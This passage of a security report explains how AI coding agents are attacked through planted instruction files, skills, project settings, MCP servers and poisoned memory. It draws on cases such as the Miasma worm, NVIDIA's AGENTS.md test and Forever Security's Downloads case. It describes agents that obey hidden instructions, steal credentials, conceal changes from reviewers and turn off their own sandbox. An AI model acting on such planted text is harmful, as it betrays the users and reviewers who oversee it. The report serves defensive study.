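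Attackers were using this method by 2026. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Socket traced across three public software registries, with more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions. The attacker also planted rules files for Cursor and CLAUDE.md files for Claude Code, with instructions written in zero-width characters. According to Notebookcheck, an assistant that read them would mistake the task for a routine security scan, and running it would send secrets from the developer's machine to the attacker. The attacker also proposed changes to three open-source AI projects, BrowserUse, LangChain and LangFlow, to test whether the files would get through code review. If a maintainer had accepted one, the file would have reached everyone who opened the project with a coding agent.

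An attacker may not need to hide the text. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) report that the number of skill files with risky or malicious instructions submitted to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, had been rising since the start of 2026, though not all of these files were necessarily harmful. One file told the agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address as "maintenance", and not to mention it because the user might find the process confusing. The file had been active for nearly two months, and no scanner had flagged it. Most scanners look for known malicious code, but this file was a page of ordinary English.

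### Repositories that arrive with instructions

Someone who downloads a project to read its code or fix a bug may not know that it contains a rules file, unlike a developer who deliberately takes one from a public collection.

In *When Your Repo Starts Talking* (2025), David Abutbul of Prompt Security found that, by default, the chat feature in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, searched the open project for AGENTS.md and added its text to every request. In Abutbul's demonstration, a developer opened a project with an AGENTS.md that looked like workflow notes and asked Copilot a routine question. The agent summarised internal project material and emailed it to an outside address. Abutbul says the developer could have typed a single letter with the same result.

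The developer saw the agent describe its work as a security audit or health check. The attack depended on a tool for sending email and would have needed another channel without one. Abutbul withheld the text of the file and reports no answer from Microsoft. Abutbul also criticises the AGENTS.md standard, which has no security model and doesn't specify what a harness should do with a file from a stranger.

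A person was at the screen in Abutbul's demonstration, but Amit Waizman of Backslash, another security company, studied Codex in *exec* mode, which runs a task from start to finish without asking for approval and is meant for automated pipelines. In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, Waizman (2026) put a short instruction in AGENTS.md to copy a file of cloud credentials before every task, then asked Codex to say hello. The agent wrote that it was "first applying the project-required pre-task command", copied the credentials to a temporary folder and said hello.

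That remark appeared in the agent's log. Waizman says the terminal output looked normal, although the command might have appeared among the progress messages and looked like a setup step. Waizman also says that in interactive mode, Codex would have asked the user before running the command.

The credentials didn't leave the machine in this test. The sandbox, which restricts what an agent's commands can do, limited where Codex could write but not what it could read, so Codex could collect cloud keys and the tokens developers use to publish packages. The sandbox also blocked network access by default, so an attacker would have needed a run with the network switched on, or some other way to retrieve the copy.

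Current versions of Codex block the instruction that Waizman used. The model refuses and stops if a command before the task targets a known credential file. Waizman doubts that this will catch disguised commands or a theft split into several innocent-looking steps, and argues that protection shouldn't depend on which mode the user picked. Waizman also points out that any program that can write to AGENTS.md can plant the same text, so an attacker doesn't have to own the repository. That program could be another agent with few privileges that has just read something malicious.

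According to *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, the Miasma worm used this route in a real campaign. It added a Cursor rule that applied to every file in a project and told the agent to run a setup script, supposedly to initialise the project. It also changed project settings so that the same script would run without a model deciding to run it.

### Dependencies that write a file during a build

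An instruction file can appear in a project after a developer has reviewed the repository and found none. Most projects depend on packages written by other people, and installing or building a package often runs some of its code, which can create files in the project folder.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tried planting an instruction file through Codex in 2025. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and used a library the team had written for the attack. The team asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex built the program in an isolated environment with no internet access, and the build ran the library's code. The library checked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment, so it would do nothing on an ordinary developer's machine. When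 it found the setting, it wrote an AGENTS.md file.

The new file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the user's request and tell nobody about the delay. The agent was also to leave a comment in the code for any AI system that might summarise the change. Codex added the delay and the comment. A second model then summarised the pull request (the proposed change that a developer reviews before accepting it) without mentioning the delay.

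A developer who read only the summary would have seen a normal change of greeting. They could still have inspected the changed lines, which included a comment with a request for AI summarisers to keep quiet. The greeting is also unchanged in the modified program that NVIDIA prints, so anyone who ran it and waited five minutes would have noticed.

It is less clear what authority the text had. NVIDIA says the agent detected the file after the build and followed it as project configuration. But Vaughan's account implies that Codex had already collected its instruction files for the session. If so, the new file would have reached the model only as tool output, when the agent opened it.

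NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much the attack added beyond what an ordinary malicious dependency could do, and whether a reviewer would see the changed lines. NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits and that AI-assisted attacks can adapt. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already be running code in the build.

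Even so, the instruction file helps the attacker. In NVIDIA's setup, the library's code ran in a closed environment with no network connection, where it could do little harm. The file let the attacker use the agent to get changes out of that environment in a pull request, which becomes part of the product if a reviewer accepts it.

*Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) lists install or build steps in Python, Node.js, Ruby and Rust that can run a package's code, as in Go. It also notes that a dependency can write to the project's main folder or to any subfolder on the path to where the agent starts. On a developer's own computer, an install script usually has the developer's permissions, so without a sandbox it could also write to the personal instruction file that Codex loads in every project.

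### An AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a malicious instruction file in a Downloads folder. A Downloads folder changes whenever a browser saves a file there, without the edits, installations or version updates that change a project folder.

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents. Its *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine, mid-session, from installing function-color, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The package was already known to be part of a malware campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years, so blocking it was routine. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, looked further because the instruction to install it had come from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, not from a project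 or another package.

The file described in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) targeted Codex. It was 13 KB long and read like a company's engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented installing a package as setting up tools before starting the user's task. The researchers believe the length and dull tone helped, because the agent refuses a short request to install the package.

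Forever blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, but it never found out how the file got there. Forever stated that nobody had put it there, but it could not have known this, because a website, another program or a person may have done so. The article's subtitle, according to which attackers drop such files from the web, also goes beyond what Forever could know.

It's also uncertain how much damage the package would have done. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the campaign delivers malware to Windows computers, but the install command David describes relied on a program launcher that exists only on macOS. Forever advises treating any machine with the package installed as compromised. By 26 October, npm had replaced the package with a placeholder.

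### The laboratory reconstruction

Forever then tested whether a website could plant such a file and whether an agent would follow it. Most news coverage quoted the success rates from these tests.

| | Customer's machine | Codex test | Claude Code test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the file | Unknown | The same unknown author | Forever Security |
| What the agent did | Tried to install a known malicious package | Changed its own settings and ran the attacker's command | Redirected its requests to Forever's server |
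| Outcome | Forever's software blocked the installation | Success in over 90 percent of tries | Success in about half of tries |

Forever built a web page that saved an AGENTS.md file to the visitor's Downloads folder without a click. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page with harmless text. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval first. Operating systems won't run a program from the internet until the user approves it, but that check doesn't apply to a text file.

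The user must then start an agent in the folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy their downloads or work on a file that has just arrived. By Forever's count, about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, and *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. But Forever's customers are companies, and a firm with a thousand developers presumably counts even if only one of them did it, so the one-half figure is weak evidence of how common the habit is among individuals.

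Markovic writes that Codex's trust check extends to AGENTS.md. Even if it does, the check gives little protection here, because the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

For the Codex test, Forever used the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine. Whatever task the user gave, Codex first edited its global settings to add an MCP server. The command to start that server installed the package through the macOS launcher to escape Codex's control. Codex also started a second copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox switched off. David says the file contained the instruction to do this, but KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) quotes Forever calling it "a flag the model wrote itself". Since the new settings applied to the whole computer, every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, even after the user deleted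 AGENTS.md.

Forever reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90 percent of attempts. According to Markovic, most of those attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The rate therefore measures how often Codex obeyed the instruction file, which is the relevant measure here, rather than how many malware infections occurred.

The Claude Code test used a different file with a different aim. Forever wrote a CLAUDE.md that asked the agent to change the address to which it sends its requests, and presented the new address as the company's internal gateway. Each request carries the user's login token, so the token went to Forever's server, and Forever then used it to get service from Anthropic as that user. The server could also send back commands for the agent to run. KIberblick reports that Claude Code saved the setting in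 about half of the tries, and that Forever got its own code to run within the same session in about a fifth. (*An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* gives half as the rate for running code as well, but its wording may merge the two steps.)

Forever found Claude Code much harder to fool. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses changes that look wrong. But the two rates aren't a fair comparison of the products, because an attacker wrote the file for Codex, the researchers wrote the one for Claude Code, and the files called for different actions.

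An attacker may now need only one file name. According to KIberblick, since September Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. An AGENTS.md in Downloads can therefore also affect a session in a project unpacked there, even if the user has a personal CLAUDE.md in their home settings. Codex would miss the file in a project unpacked there because its search is narrower.

### Flaw or intended behaviour

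Vendors have mostly treated these attacks as outside their responsibility. Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI each responded along these lines. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the Downloads case, but both companies advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever agrees that there is nothing for them to patch, and says an agent that obeys AGENTS.md is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page.

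There is a good argument for this view. An instruction file is useless if the agent doesn't follow it, and no harness can determine from the text whether a colleague or an intruder wrote "install this first". Developers already run other people's build scripts, which can do anything an agent's commands can do. Waizman, who considers the Codex behaviour a vulnerability, also compares instruction files with Makefiles (files of build commands) but draws the opposite conclusion. Teams check Makefiles because they know they are dangerous, but they don't yet check AGENTS.md, and Codex runs in *exec* mode without asking them to check it.

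The disagreement depends largely on what a person agrees to by starting an agent in a folder. If they wrote the project themselves, it's reasonable to assume they accept the instructions there. Someone who has just cloned a stranger's project has chosen the code but probably not the stranger's instructions to the agent, although they could have read them. In Downloads, checking the folder gives little protection, because a new file can appear afterward. Checking a project gives little protection against Karliner's invisible characters, because a person reading the file can't see them. OpenAI's argument is therefore most convincing when applied to NVIDIA's attack, where the attacker already had code running, and much less convincing when applied to a text file from a website.

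The comparison with phishing also supports the other side. Browser makers added warnings about known phishing sites, even though their software displayed those pages correctly. A phishing page also needs a person to type in a password, whereas the agent can carry out the harmful step itself.

An agent can also obey instructions only in part. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says a model should keep its actions in proportion to the objective, favour reversible steps and avoid bad surprises. A user who asks for help with a downloaded spreadsheet would be surprised to find that the agent had edited the settings for every future session. By that standard, Codex should have questioned the step even if AGENTS.md had the user's full authority. OpenAI also writes that the Model Spec describes a target its models do not yet fully meet, and that it covers the model rather than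 the whole product.

The vendors have added more protections than their replies suggest. GitHub added its warning about hidden text seven weeks after assigning responsibility to users. OpenAI's model now refuses the credential theft that Waizman demonstrated, and Claude Code asks before changing the address it sends requests to. Each measure interrupts one harmful action or exposes one method of concealment, but the harness still loads the file with the same authority.

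Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. A vendor that accepted responsibility would have to make its agents ask more questions, and customers buy agents partly to avoid answering questions. Pillar Security, Prompt Security, Backslash and Forever all sell protection against attacks like these. Companies that sell monitoring benefit from a problem that no vendor can patch, although Forever's customer did have the file.

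## Project settings that run code before the first prompt

The Miasma worm's Cursor rule contained an instruction for the model to run a setup script, which the model could have refused to do. For Claude Code, the worm left a settings file with a hook that ran the same script at the start of every session. The harness runs hooks itself, without involving the model.

Inherited text works only if the model follows it, so training the model to be more suspicious of such text can help. Inherited settings may name a program to start, an address to contact or a folder to search for commands. The harness applies them in ordinary program code, without any input from the model, so training the model can't help. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, sorts planted files the same way. Files planted for Claude Code and VS Code run code directly, while those for Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot and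 Aider steer the model. Fogel argues that the two problems need different controls.

Teams commit settings to a repository, as they do instruction files, so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same setup. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) observe in *Caught in the Hook* that developers think of these files as information about a project and rarely review them as strictly as code.

### From opening the folder to the first prompt

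A session typically starts in the order below, although harnesses differ and some steps overlap.

| Step | What happens | Project-controlled code that can run |
|---|---|---|
| Open the folder | An editor checks for tasks to run on opening | Those tasks, if the editor doesn't ask for trust first |
| Read settings | The harness reads settings and collects facts with programs such as Git | Several routes in older versions of Claude Code |
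| Ask for trust | The user accepts or refuses the folder | None |
| Start MCP servers | The harness starts each local server | The command in the server's definition |
| Run hooks | The harness runs commands set for the start of a session | Those commands; Codex asks for a separate approval |
| Build the context | The harness adds instruction files, facts about the project and the output of hooks | In Claude Code, a program in the project that has the name "git" |
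| Accept the first prompt | The user types a request | Commands inside a skill, once the skill loads |

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) focuses on the steps between the trust question and the prompt. Codex already had a strong check on hooks at this stage. Since version 0.122.0, it has ignored hooks in untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 began storing a hash of each hook's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and skipping the hook until the user reviews that exact text. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at launch. The researchers therefore looked for a way to run code without a hook.

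A remote MCP server is a web service, but a local one is a program that the harness starts on the developer's machine. A Codex project can define a local server in its own settings file. In one test, a project defined a server that ran a Python script from the project. The script ran as soon as the user trusted the folder, without waiting for the user to enter a prompt or for a request for the server's tools. Codex therefore asks the user twice before running a project's hook but only once before starting its MCP server, although both can run the same command.

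Claude Code runs Git commands at launch, and Datadog Security Labs used them to run its own script. When a program runs "git" without a full path, the operating system searches a list of folders called PATH and uses the first match. A project's settings can change PATH, so the researchers put one of the project's folders at the front and placed a script named "git" there. Claude Code ran the script, which recorded that it had run and then called the real Git, so the session continued normally.

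Other variables have similar effects. BASH_ENV can make Bash run a file when it starts, and NODE_OPTIONS and PYTHONPATH can change what Node.js and Python load. Any program can give a variable its own meaning, so no list of forbidden names can be complete, as Datadog Security Labs argues.

Anything a session-start hook prints also goes into the model's context, so an attacker can use the hook to add instructions to every conversation. Fogel considers this less reliable than running a command, because Claude Code marks the text as a reminder and the model may report suspicious instructions to the user.

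### Code that ran before the user answered

A trust question protects the user only if nothing from the project runs before they answer. Several versions of Claude Code ran project code before the answer, some during routine checks. The table lists the main flaws by public identifier, mostly CVE numbers.

| Flaw | What a project could do | Fixed in | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65099 | Run code through Yarn before the trust question | 1.0.39 | 19 November 2025 |
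| GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | Run hooks after a warning that didn't make this clear | 1.0.87 | 29 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start MCP servers before the user answered | 1.0.111 | 3 October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Send the user's API key to another server before the trust question | 2.0.65 | 21 January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Skip the trust question | 2.1.53 | March 2026 |

Claude Code ran `yarn --version`, which reports the version of Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages. Yarn first reads the project's configuration file, which can name plugins to load or another copy of Yarn to run, so the command could run code supplied by the project. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, calculated as if the victim had to do nothing. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-65099 (GCVE-0-2025-65099)* (2025), the victim had to start Claude Code in an untrusted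 folder on a machine with Yarn 3.0 or later, so the score is a little high. A related record in GCVE (2025), CVE-2025-59828, covers plugins in Yarn 2.0 and later and has the same fix.

A project's Git configuration can also cause code to run before the trust dialog. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry logged what Claude Code did before the dialog and found `git status` among the commands. The configuration can name a program that lists changed files, and Git runs that program whenever it reports the project's status. VS Code and the JetBrains editors had the same flaw years earlier. Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the dialog in version 2.0.34, but version 2.0.50 still ran `git log`. Nizry configured a project so that Git would use a script to check commit signatures, and the script ran before the dialog.

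An attacker can't deliver this Git attack with a link to a repository, because cloning creates a fresh Git configuration on the user's machine. The victim would have to receive the whole folder, for example in an archive. Cloning does copy Claude Code's own settings file, and Nizry found two more attack routes in it: a setting that names a script for supplying the user's API key, and a hook. Anthropic had fixed all of these in version 2.0.71 by 16 December 2025.

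Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, reported three flaws in the same settings file. In July 2025 they wrote a project hook that opened the calculator. The trust dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected to be asked again before the hook ran, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) describes the flaw as an insufficient warning. Anthropic fixed it by rewriting the dialog, but hooks continued to run after approval.

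CVE-2025-59536, the next flaw they reported, concerned MCP servers. Two settings automatically approve a project's servers, and the project itself could turn them on. When the researchers turned them on this way, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the US government's record, confirms that versions before 1.0.111 could run project code before the user accepted the dialog. According to GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaw when it became public.

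Their last report, which became CVE-2026-21852, concerned the address where Claude Code sends its requests. They changed it to watch the traffic and saw requests leaving before they had answered the trust question. The requests contained file names and recent commit messages, and every one carried the user's full API key. A project could set this address, so anyone who ran `claude` in a malicious project's folder would have sent their key to the attacker. The setting took effect without the model, whereas Forever Security's CLAUDE.md worked only if the model followed its instructions to change the address.

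A stolen key could expose more than one person's work because keys in Anthropic's developer console belong to workspaces, whose members share stored files. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu used a key to have Claude make an identical copy, which they could download.

NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* confirms the leak in versions before 2.0.65, but accounts of the fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu say that Claude Code now waits for the user's approval before sending any request. Utevsky (2026) says in *TrustFall* that Anthropic stopped projects from setting the address. If the approval step was the only change, a user who approves a malicious project would still send the key to the attacker.

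Settings that run code can also be added after the project arrives. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) records that code inside Claude Code's sandbox could once create a settings file if none existed, with hooks that ran outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. Tenable describes a Cursor flaw in which a Slack message could lead the agent to edit the MCP settings, and Cursor ran the new command before the user could reject the edit.

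### Skills that run commands while they load

Skills combine text with automatic execution. In Claude Code, a skill's author can put an exclamation mark before a command in backticks. When the skill loads, the harness runs the command and replaces it with the output:

```
In the skill file:   Changes to review: !`gh pr diff`
In the context:      Changes to review: (the full text of the changes)
```

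This saves time because the model starts with the changes instead of fetching them. The model also never receives the command, so it cannot refuse to run it.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) compares the two ways of giving a command, using a skill from Clawsights, a real website that advertised a leaderboard for Claude Code users. The skill told the agent to read the user's GitHub token and upload it with a usage report. The researchers replaced the site's address with one of their own and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused.

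They then wrote a version in which the harness would run the commands for reading and uploading the token as the skill loaded, and added a line to make Claude Code pre-approve shell commands. Both commands ran before the model received the skill. The model then replied that it would not execute the skill, so a user who read the reply would have thought the attack had failed.

The model didn't reliably refuse the original skill either. In later tests with Opus 4.7, Claude Code carried out the Clawsights instructions without detecting the theft. Datadog Security Labs reports that this happened consistently but doesn't give the number of trials.

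A cloned project can include such a skill. The commands run only when someone or something uses the skill, so the attack normally comes after the first prompt, whereas a session-start hook needs no prompt. Organisations can turn the feature off for skills they don't manage.

### Worms that leave agent settings behind

The reports on Miasma rest on direct examination of the malicious files. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* takes apart a commit of 3 June 2026 to mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on web pages. The commit's title described a routine update of dependencies, but it updated none. It changed six files, and five of them existed to launch the sixth, a 4.3 MB script:

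| File | How the script starts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code settings | Hook at the start of a session |
| Gemini CLI settings | Hook at the start of a session |
| Cursor rule | An instruction to the model |
| VS Code tasks | Task that runs when the folder opens |
| package.json | The project's test command |

The analysts decoded the script without running it. The script installed Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run a second program that collected passwords and keys for cloud services, package registries and GitHub. The worm then used stolen GitHub tokens to add the same files to other projects. It reached five projects belonging to one maintainer within 49 seconds. A search of GitHub found 123 repositories with the hooks for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

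SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* repeated the search on 11 June, checked the earlier list of victims, and found the script still present on 665 branches in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts. Fogel examined a later strain, called Hades, after copying one of the attacker's repositories before it disappeared from GitHub. Fogel also cites a finding by the security company StepSecurity that the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories. In one of them, the attacker used a token stolen from a contributor and dated the commit to 2020.

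These counts show where the worm planted its files. The analysts don't know how many developers ran the script through an agent, because the worm also spread through package registries and the project's test command. They also don't know how the attacker first obtained the maintainer's token.

Both analyses also overstate how automatically the attack runs in a fresh clone. Claude Code now asks users to trust a project before it runs the project's hooks, and VS Code asks before it runs a folder's tasks. But the worm spread through projects that people had good reason to trust. Fogel notes that developers accept VS Code's trust prompt by reflex when the project comes from a colleague, and the colleague may not know that someone has stolen their token. If a developer had already trusted the project in Claude Code, the hook could arrive with the project's next update and run without another trust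 prompt.

### What a trust dialog discloses

Claude Code's trust dialog has had at least three forms. In 2025 it read, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" After Check Point's first report, Anthropic added a warning that the project's MCP definitions could run code, and users could trust the folder while leaving its MCP servers off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about whether the user created the project or trusts it. The new text includes a notice that Claude Code will be able to execute files "here", but it doesn't mention MCP servers.

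Utevsky, of the security company Adversa AI, tested version 2.1.129 in a project that defined an MCP server and approved that server in its own settings. The server started as soon as the user accepted the folder. Utevsky also objects to the word "here", because the server runs with all the user's permissions and can read keys and other projects anywhere on the machine. Three other command-line agents also started project servers after one approval, but their dialogs differed.

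| Agent | Warns about MCP servers | Lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code is more cautious when a project tries to turn off the agent's requests for permission. It shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. Utevsky finds this inconsistent because an MCP server starts without the model's involvement, whereas turning off permission requests does harm only if the model then runs something harmful.

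Anthropic declined the report. It holds that accepting a folder means consenting to the project's whole configuration. Utevsky accepts that boundary and argues only that users don't know what they are consenting to. Anthropic's own record partly supports this argument, since in 2025 the company treated an unclear warning as a security flaw. The current warning is clearer about execution than the one Anthropic fixed in 2025, but less specific than the one that replaced it.

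According to Anthropic's documentation, MCP servers in a project's `.mcp.json` file require separate approval, though some sessions skip the prompt. In Utevsky's test, the project's own settings had supplied that approval in advance. Trusting a folder also activates the permission rules in its committed settings, which can let the agent use certain tools without asking. However, rules in a user's private, untracked settings file apply even before the user trusts the folder.

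Some users get no trust dialog. The Cursor editor shipped with VS Code's trust feature turned off, so tasks set to run when a folder opens ran without asking the user, as Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) demonstrates. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the feature is still off by default. The same page warns that the feature's restricted mode breaks Cursor's AI features, and it recommends a basic text editor for untrusted projects. Users therefore can't have Cursor's agent explain an unfamiliar project in restricted mode.

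Anthropic turns off Claude Code's trust check in non-interactive runs (the `-p` flag), where no user is present to answer it. The company's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code on GitHub's servers, also turns on project MCP servers, so a proposed change can start a program there just by including an `.mcp.json` file. Utevsky's test program sent all the server's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address. The test used a repository owned by Adversa AI, so it doesn't show how many real projects expose secrets this way.

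Even a detailed dialog may not help someone under pressure to accept it, such as a job candidate who believes the folder contains a job test. In the Contagious Interview campaign, which Datadog Security Labs cites, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects.

### What one approval covers later

A project can change after someone trusts it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a maintainer who trusted their own repository months ago and now wants Claude Code to review a stranger's proposed change. The maintainer switches to the stranger's branch and opens Claude Code. The branch contains an `.mcp.json` file that defines a server named "playwright", after a common website-testing tool, but the server's command gives the attacker control of the machine. The command runs before the maintainer types anything, even if they haven't signed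 in to Claude.

This demonstration reportedly needed no settings file to approve the server, which is hard to reconcile with the separate prompt described in Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic didn't dispute the result. It replied that the behaviour was intended and that trust covers "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches", as in VS Code. Immersive Labs respond that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. The objection is fair for open-source projects, where strangers regularly propose changes and maintainers have to open them to decide whether to accept them. Anthropic does limit approval to a single session when a user starts Claude Code in their home folder.

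Cursor changed its behaviour in a similar case. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied approval of an MCP server to the server's name. An attacker could submit a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, then replace it with a malicious one. Cursor ran the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project. Debian's *CVE-2025-54136* lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and version 1.3 fixed it on 29 July. Since then, Cursor has asked for approval again even when the only change to the definition is an added space.

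Immersive Labs proposes something similar for Claude Code, which would store a hash of each configuration file when the user grants trust and ask again if any of them changes. The maintainer in their example would have learned that `.mcp.json` was new. They concede that some people would click through the extra questions.

Hashing also has a technical limit. Datadog Security Labs point out that Codex's hook review hashes the hook's definition but not the script it runs, so an attacker can edit the script without triggering a new review. The script may even be outside the project. In one of Immersive Labs' examples, the MCP definition downloads a script from a web address and runs it, so the attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the definition the user approved.

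## Memory and instructions that the agent writes for itself

An agent can also change the contents of a trusted folder by writing files there, which the harness may load in later sessions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about tax deadlines, and the page includes an instruction for AI assistants to remember a particular accountant. If the agent saves a note about the accountant, the note stays on disk after the session ends and the page is no longer in context. A month later, the harness loads the note alongside the user's real preferences, and the note may not show that it came from a web page.

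### The write-and-reload loop

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, a study of personal agents such as OpenClaw, write one run of an agent as follows, in slightly simplified symbols:

(y, Δs) = A(s, t, x)

s′ = s ⊕ Δs

Here s is the agent's stored state, such as its memory and instruction files, t is the task, and x is outside material that the agent reads, such as an email. The run produces a reply y, which the user sees, and a change Δs to the stored state. The symbol ⊕ means applying that change, so the next session starts from s′. If the user later makes a request q that involves no outside material, the run is:

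(b, Δs₂) = A(s′, q, ∅)

The email no longer appears, but anything the agent copied from it is in s′ and can affect its behaviour, b. The user sees the agent's replies but normally has to open files to see what changed in s.

Some runs start without a request from the user. During a periodic check-in in OpenClaw, for example, the agent may look through the inbox and notify the user only if something meets a condition the user has set. So it can read an email and change its memory without messaging the user.

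Web developers have long dealt with a similar problem called cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to deliver the attacker's code to a visitor, whose browser runs it as part of the site. In reflected cross-site scripting, the attacker typically puts the code in a link, and the site copies it from the resulting request into the page it sends back, so it affects people who follow that link. In stored cross-site scripting, the site saves the code, for example in a comment, and delivers it to everyone who later opens the page.

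*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary indirect prompt injection to reflected cross-site scripting, and a planted memory to stored cross-site scripting. The comparison fits how long each attack lasts, but a browser runs whatever code the page contains, whereas a model may refuse an instruction, and an agent often decides what to save.

Security organisations now treat poisoned memory as a separate risk. OWASP (2025), a community best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a similar list for AI agents in December 2025, with an entry called Memory & Context Poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a co-lead of that entry, explains that poisoned memory is a problem because the agent keeps using the corrupted text in later planning and tool use.

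### Moving text to a higher role or a wider scope

Li and colleagues define two kinds of escalation that can occur when an agent copies text from a source *j* to a source *k*. In their symbols, s is a source's content, ρ its role and σ its scope:

Role escalation: sⱼ ≃ sₖ and ρⱼ < ρₖ

Scope escalation: sⱼ ≃ sₖ and σⱼ < σₖ

The sign ≃ means the two texts are the same or similar. Role escalation moves text to a source with more authority, and scope escalation moves it to a source that reaches more sessions. Copying a sentence from a web page into the user's personal instruction file does both.

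To find out how often such copying works, Li and colleagues listed every pair of sources within a harness in which one had a higher role or a wider scope than the other. The 282 sources they had confirmed in twelve harnesses gave 1,761 candidate paths. Of these, 940 raised only the role, 640 only the scope, and 181 both.

The researchers tested each path in two runs. In the first, the lower source contained an instruction to write some text into the higher one. For the second run, they removed that instruction, kept whatever the agent had written, and restarted the agent with an unrelated request, such as summarising the project. The copied text asked for something harmless and easy to detect, like running a "hello world" script or adding a tag to the reply.

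With GPT-5.5, the copied text loaded in 1,315 paths (74.7 percent) and changed the agent's behaviour in 1,034 (58.7 percent). The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gave almost the same totals, 1,284 and 1,028. The results with GPT-5.5 varied between harnesses:

| Harness | Candidate paths | Text loaded | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 468 | 225 | 222 |
| OpenCode | 246 | 197 | 148 |
| Goose | 244 | 236 | 173 |
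| Hermes Agent | 171 | 149 | 90 |
| Codex | 127 | 92 | 80 |
| Cline | 103 | 94 | 80 |
| Gemini CLI | 102 | 102 | 65 |
| Kimi CLI | 74 | 39 | 34 |
| Aider | 62 | 42 | 24 |
| Pi | 58 | 39 | 38 |
| Qwen Code | 55 | 55 | 42 |
| Claude Code | 51 | 45 | 38 |

OpenClaw, OpenCode and Goose account for more than half of the paths, so the overall percentages depend heavily on them. In OpenClaw, fewer than half of the texts loaded, but nearly all of those changed the agent's behaviour. In Gemini CLI, every text loaded and more than a third had no effect. Li and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. In that run, 36 texts loaded and 31 changed behaviour, both slightly fewer than with GPT-5.5.

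Some paths failed because the higher source can't hold a whole sentence. For instance, a folder name or an environment variable may accept only a short value. Other paths failed because the higher source loads only if the user has turned on a feature or installed a plugin.

These percentages aren't success rates for real attacks, because a model has little reason to refuse to print a greeting and an attacker would ask for something worse. However, Li and colleagues used one simple template throughout, and they expect that instructions written by a person could work on more paths.

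### Agents that change their own settings

Li and colleagues found that ten of the twelve harnesses could change their own settings in permissive mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval at each step. The other two, Claude Code and Aider, still asked the user.

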